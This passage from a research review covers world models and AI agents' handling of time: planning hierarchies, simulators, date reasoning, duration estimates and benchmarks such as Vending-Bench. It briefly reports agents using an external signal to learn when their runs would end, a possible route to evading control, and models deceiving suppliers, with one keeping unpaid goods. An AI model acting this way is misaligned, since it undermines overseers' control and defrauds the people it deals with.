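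Two changes contributed, and most of the gain required both. First, each higher level has its own description, which keeps the robot's position but makes the pose of its legs harder to recover, since nobody can predict a leg's position many strides ahead. Distances in this description rise smoothly along the corridors, whereas at the lowest level nearly every distant place seems equally far from the goal. Second, the hierarchy splits a long search into short ones. In the three-level model, a single-level search using the more abstract measure of distance gave at most 22%. A hierarchy that used the same description at every level reached a little over half of the 73%.

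On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a two-level model did at least as well as the single-level one, but models with three and four levels did poorly. This is probably because Push-T's recordings are short, a problem that recurs with clipped video. Each training clip has to lie within one recording and be long enough for the highest level to take several steps, so the three-level model could use only 58% as many of the recorded transitions as the single-level model, and the four-level model only 14%.

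*WARP-JEPA* (2026) suggests that better search can't make up for this. It takes hierarchical models that are already trained and adds networks that learn to propose plans. This raised the four-level result in AntMaze from 62.0% to as much as 88.7%, but the best four-level result in Push-T was 1.2%.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues also trained a model on DROID, a collection of videos of people remotely controlling real robot arms to handle objects in many different scenes. At first, the model's descriptions captured the background and left out the robot, because the background stays the same throughout a recording and is easy to predict. The training included a safeguard against giving every picture the same description, but it constrains only the overall distribution of descriptions, and descriptions of many different backgrounds satisfy it. The researchers solved the problem by also requiring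 that a small network be able to recover the action from two successive descriptions, which depends on how the two are related.

No robot has yet carried out the plans that succeeded on DROID. The researchers had no robot or simulator for these scenes, so they measured how closely the planned path of the robot's hand followed the path a person had chosen. They name control of a physical robot as the next step.

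### Interactive simulators

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world that a user or an agent can move through. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes a world that runs in real time at 24 frames per second, stays consistent for minutes and changes in response to text commands. The Decoder lists Genie 3's limits as a restricted set of actions, interactions of only a few minutes and unreliable simulation of several agents at once. DeepMind released its successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, according to an article by Cao Xiuying in *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). The article includes no results for agents or robots that use Genie 4.

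A simulation that stays consistent for minutes is useful for training an agent, but it may still be inaccurate. A simulated pendulum with a period 1% too long can swing for an hour without a visible fault. An agent that trains in such a simulation for millions of steps also has far more chances to find errors in it than a planner that compares a dozen plans. Showing that Genie 4 works as a planning tool would require tests like ProWorld's and measurements of how agents trained in it perform in reality.

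Cao also reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence examined 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots, self-driving cars and drones. It found that the benchmarks were fragmented and often detached from real use, and that some of their builders also competed on them.

### When short plans are enough

Short plans with frequent correction already work when the relevant state is visible and changes slowly relative to planning time, and mistakes can be undone. Finding a place in a building is the best-supported example. A robot that takes a wrong turn can see the mistake in its next view and walk back, losing only time. Filling a bottle also meets these conditions if the robot can see the water and react within a fraction of a second.

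Longer plans without correction require much greater accuracy. To stay within a tenth of a cycle over 1,000 cycles, a model's estimate of the period must be accurate to within 0.01%, but many video generators get speed wrong by tens of per cent. Better timestamps would help, but observing a visible rhythm again is usually easier. H-JEPA's results suggest that using fewer, larger prediction steps can extend a plan, if the training recordings are long enough to show what those steps do.

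Observation helps least when an action has a delayed effect. If a robot leaves the yeast out of a dough, the dough looks much the same for the first few minutes, and the robot doesn't see the mistake until an hour later. To prevent the mistake, the model has to predict the result an hour ahead, before the robot starts. To learn to do this, it needs data in which someone left the yeast out and kept recording long enough to show that the dough didn't rise.

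## Language-model agents and the passage of time

Suppose a baker tells a chat assistant that some dough has just started to rise, and later asks whether it is ready. After one minute the right answer is no, and after two hours it is probably yes. Unless the software around the model adds the time to each message, the model receives the same text in both cases, so it has the same probability p of answering yes. It is right with probability 1 − p after one minute and p after two hours, which averages one half for any p. Better training can't raise that average. Without the time, the model can only ask how long it has been. Adding a timestamp to each message easily solves the problem, because the two texts then differ.

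Nothing inside a language model tracks how much time passes between messages. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it does no computing until the next message arrives. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this its standby state. They point out that the amount of text doesn't show how long a pause lasted, since a user may think for minutes and type one line, or paste a long document in a second. The training text is also little help with the date, because much of it is undated and "today" refers to different days in different documents.

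While the model is writing, it has an indirect measure of time. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Wang, Bai and colleagues relate the two by

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

The model has no direct access to how many seconds each token takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 20 on a consumer one, and 8 through an online service with network delays. The model can't convert a token count to seconds without knowing the rate, just as someone watching a film of a pendulum can't convert its period from frames to seconds without knowing the frame rate.

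A language-model agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, can usually look up the date and time. It may still fail to notice that an old plan has expired, to estimate how long a task will take, or to act at the right moment.

### Dates and expired plans

Most current models can calculate with dates almost perfectly. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 70 questions each, such as whether a stated date had already passed. Four answered at least 69 correctly. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, answered 57, and all its errors were on past dates.

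The researchers then tested whether the models use this skill in a conversation. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May. The saved notes include instructions to fast and bring documents, and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. The user later returns and asks how to plan the evening. The researchers varied only the date on a simulated clock. Before 6 May, the assistant should help the user prepare. A month later, it should drop the preparations but not assume that the check-up took place, because the record contains no evidence that it did.

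Four of the models also showed their reasoning. They checked the clock in 157 of 168 conversations when the message didn't give the date, and in only 30 of 168 when it did. So they usually looked up the time when they needed it. But of the 92 answers where the appointment had passed and the model had checked the clock, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming.

Across three versions of the test, 116 of 346 answers told the user to prepare even though the model's reasoning stated that the date had passed. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted in June that 6 May was over, then advised the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow.

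Su and colleagues suspect that models read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if the user had just written them. When the researchers supplied the clock reading themselves, the error was more common after a longer absence, occurring in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. Every saved record contained a note with words like these, so the errors might be rarer with notes that use only calendar dates.

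Adding the current date to the user's message reduced the number of these errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of answers. Stating whether the appointment's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. A program can work this out with one subtraction before the model answers. However, the statement may have led the model to assume that the appointment had taken place. Of 189 answers given with it, 102 contained words associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had recorded the outcome. That count is probably too high, since it includes cautious phrases such as "if you have completed it".

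Language models can avoid this error. Given the same clock and notes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24 answers after checking the clock, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21.

### Stale information

An agent also has to decide whether something it looked up earlier is still true. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations about subjects that change at different speeds, from archived records to share prices. Each conversation came in three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the user's last question. People judged whether the assistant should look the information up again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where they clearly preferred one option.

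The score averages two percentages: how often a model looked something up when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. The baker's example would suggest about that score, because the three versions of a conversation were identical to the model. With timestamps, the versions differed, but no model scored more than 65%.

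Timestamps mostly made the models look things up more often, whether or not people thought a lookup was necessary. The models also looked things up more in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 models contained a timestamp.

Telling the models how long the pause lasted made little difference. This is compatible with the result on expired appointments because the two tasks require different knowledge. A model told that an appointment's date has passed needs no further information to identify it as expired, but a model told that ten minutes have passed still has to estimate how fast the information changes. Ten minutes matter for a share price but not for the radius of the Earth.

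A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect either. Detailed instructions with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but they helped few of the other models. Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained several open models on pairs of better and worse decisions, and all of them improved greatly on scenarios they hadn't been trained on. The trained models had at most eight billion parameters, and all the models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

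### Estimating how long something takes

Text length can indicate how long writing took if the writing speed is constant. Wang, Bai and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of answers of very different lengths, told them that the same model had written both at the same speed, and asked which had taken longer. Accuracy ranged from 66.8% for the smaller Qwen model to 91.5% for QwQ-32B, which reasons step by step before it answers.

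The researchers then added timestamps indicating that the longer answer had taken less time. QwQ-32B followed the timestamps and was right 99.2% of the time, but the smaller Qwen model's accuracy dropped to 26.8%. Smaller models evidently tended to rely on length even when the timestamps contradicted it.

The models that Garikaparthi tested on 68 short tasks overestimated how long they would take, predicting tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. The models may overestimate because their training text describes how long people take.

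Garikaparthi also reports that GPT-5 correctly picked the slower of two tasks in only 2 of 11 pairs where the task labelled harder was faster. This is weak evidence because there were few pairs, and in some of them the two tasks took nearly the same time, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

Newer agents estimate better, at least on longer work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, from quiz questions to research projects, and compared the forecasts with separate runs. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median run took 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could generally tell long tasks from short ones, but a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to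 3.8.

The same researchers asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the full record of the session, Sol's typical answer was off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from the record, Sol's factor rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. The agents had been reading the elapsed time from the record, so an ordinary log with timestamps is enough for this task.

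### Working for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told each agent how long to work on a task, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent received every task three times, and the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed | Increase in running time for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
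| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. In one run with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, which was too late to help it meet the deadline, and it answered after 15 minutes.

These results measure both how well agents follow an instruction and how well they keep time. Fable's forecasts were the most accurate of the three, but how long it ran depended mostly on how long the task needed. The requested time had far more effect on open-ended work, where Fable could always improve the result.

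An agent can also end on time without using the time well. In 49 on-time runs on practical tasks, Astra was still working near the end in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24, and sleeping until the time was up in 14. Asking for much more time raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. For a quiz question, most users would probably prefer an agent that stopped when it had the answer.

Agents can adjust to a deadline if they receive a countdown. Wang, Bai and colleagues had models steer through a grid to find a bomb before it exploded. Each token of reasoning used up simulated time, and the models saw the seconds remaining at every step. QwQ-32B and a Llama model reasoned more briefly as time ran out, while the larger Qwen model, whose reasoning was already short, barely changed.

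An agent can know about a deadline and still be too slow to meet it. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates a working day in an organisation, cites a result from an earlier benchmark, Gaia2, whose simulated world keeps changing while the model writes. When the researchers removed the delay caused by writing, one model's success rate in time-sensitive scenarios rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, so about a third of its failures were due to its speed alone.

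*CoworkerBench* advances simulated time by the same amount per turn for every model, 30 seconds by default, so that results do not depend on the speed of the computer. This makes comparisons fairer, but it rules out live meetings and processes that continue while the agent works. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with events that happen while it is still thinking, such as a pot boiling over.

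Better timing could also help an agent evade control. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a public investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. The researchers' own experiments did not test whether agents use timing to deceive anyone.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether an agent can run a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders goods by email, fills the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Deliveries can arrive late, suppliers can go out of business, and sales depend on the weekday, the season and the weather. The agent therefore has to track pending deliveries and reorder before stock runs out.

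In the first version, from February 2025, every model had some runs that went badly wrong. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. The current version includes better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

Recent models end the year with far more than the $500 they start with. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout.

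These balances show that agents can now manage delayed deliveries over thousands of steps, but they don't measure timing separately, because success also depends on finding cheap suppliers and bargaining with them. Some of the agents' success may also come from deception. Andon Labs found that all three newly tested models deceived suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

The simulation also removes most of the waiting. The year averages roughly 8 to 16 messages per simulated day, and they follow one another quickly. In a real shop, hours would pass between messages, and another program would have to start the model again when a delivery failed to arrive.

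### Long tasks that don't need a clock

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The researchers, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, call this task length the model's time horizon. On their own, these results seem to show that agents have no serious problem with time.

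The 27-hour figure measures difficulty by how long a skilled person would take. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs or whether the agent can tell how long it has been running. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that such figures are imprecise for the longest tasks, partly because the human times are often estimates. In March, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

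Even with this uncertainty, the results are strong evidence that language models can carry out long and complicated work. They are weaker evidence about how models handle elapsed time, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, in which the date rarely matters. Files stay as the agent left them, and a test that failed before a break usually fails afterwards for the same reason. An agent that stopped for a week halfway through could read the files, run the tests and carry on.

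In Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues' *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), language models won about 11% of games of FLUX, a new game with written rules, when they had to keep track of the game's state themselves. Agents with direct access to the state won about 79%, but they had also trained on the game, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from access to the state.

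### Repairs for tasks that depend on time

Some tasks turn out differently if the agent stops for a few hours. A live server it is watching may crash, a delivery it is waiting for may arrive, a colleague it is arranging to meet may go home, and bread it is baking may burn. These tasks expose failures that coding tasks can hide, and putting the date in the prompt is not enough for any of them.

An agent that has to wait needs a timer outside the model, because a model does nothing between messages. It can't check an oven at three o'clock unless another program sends it a message then. If the time of an event can't be predicted, as with a server crash, the program can start the agent at regular intervals. An agent that checks every ten minutes will detect a crash after five minutes on average and ten at most. The right interval depends on how much damage a delay would do, and the user or developer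 has to set it if the agent can't estimate that reliably.

An agent that coordinates with people should put calendar dates and the time of writing in its notes, since "tomorrow" becomes wrong after a day. Software can then calculate which dates have passed and give the model the result. This fix removed the errors about expired appointments. The notes should also record whether each event took place, or the agent will have to ask.

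Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can teach models, at least small ones, how quickly different kinds of information go out of date, which clocks and notes can't do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think that agents could learn to control their running time if developers rewarded them for following instructions about duration, but they haven't tested this. *ChronoState* (2026) proposes giving the model the elapsed time as a hidden number instead of as text in the prompt.

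Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm. A simulation can compress a year of deliveries into a much shorter run, so the agent gets far more practice. But the simulation has to keep running while the agent thinks, or the agent won't learn that thinking takes time.

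An agent also needs observations of physical processes. The baker's assistant can use a timer to determine that two hours have passed, but dough rises more slowly in a cold kitchen. The assistant has to see the dough, or ask the baker to look, before it can answer.
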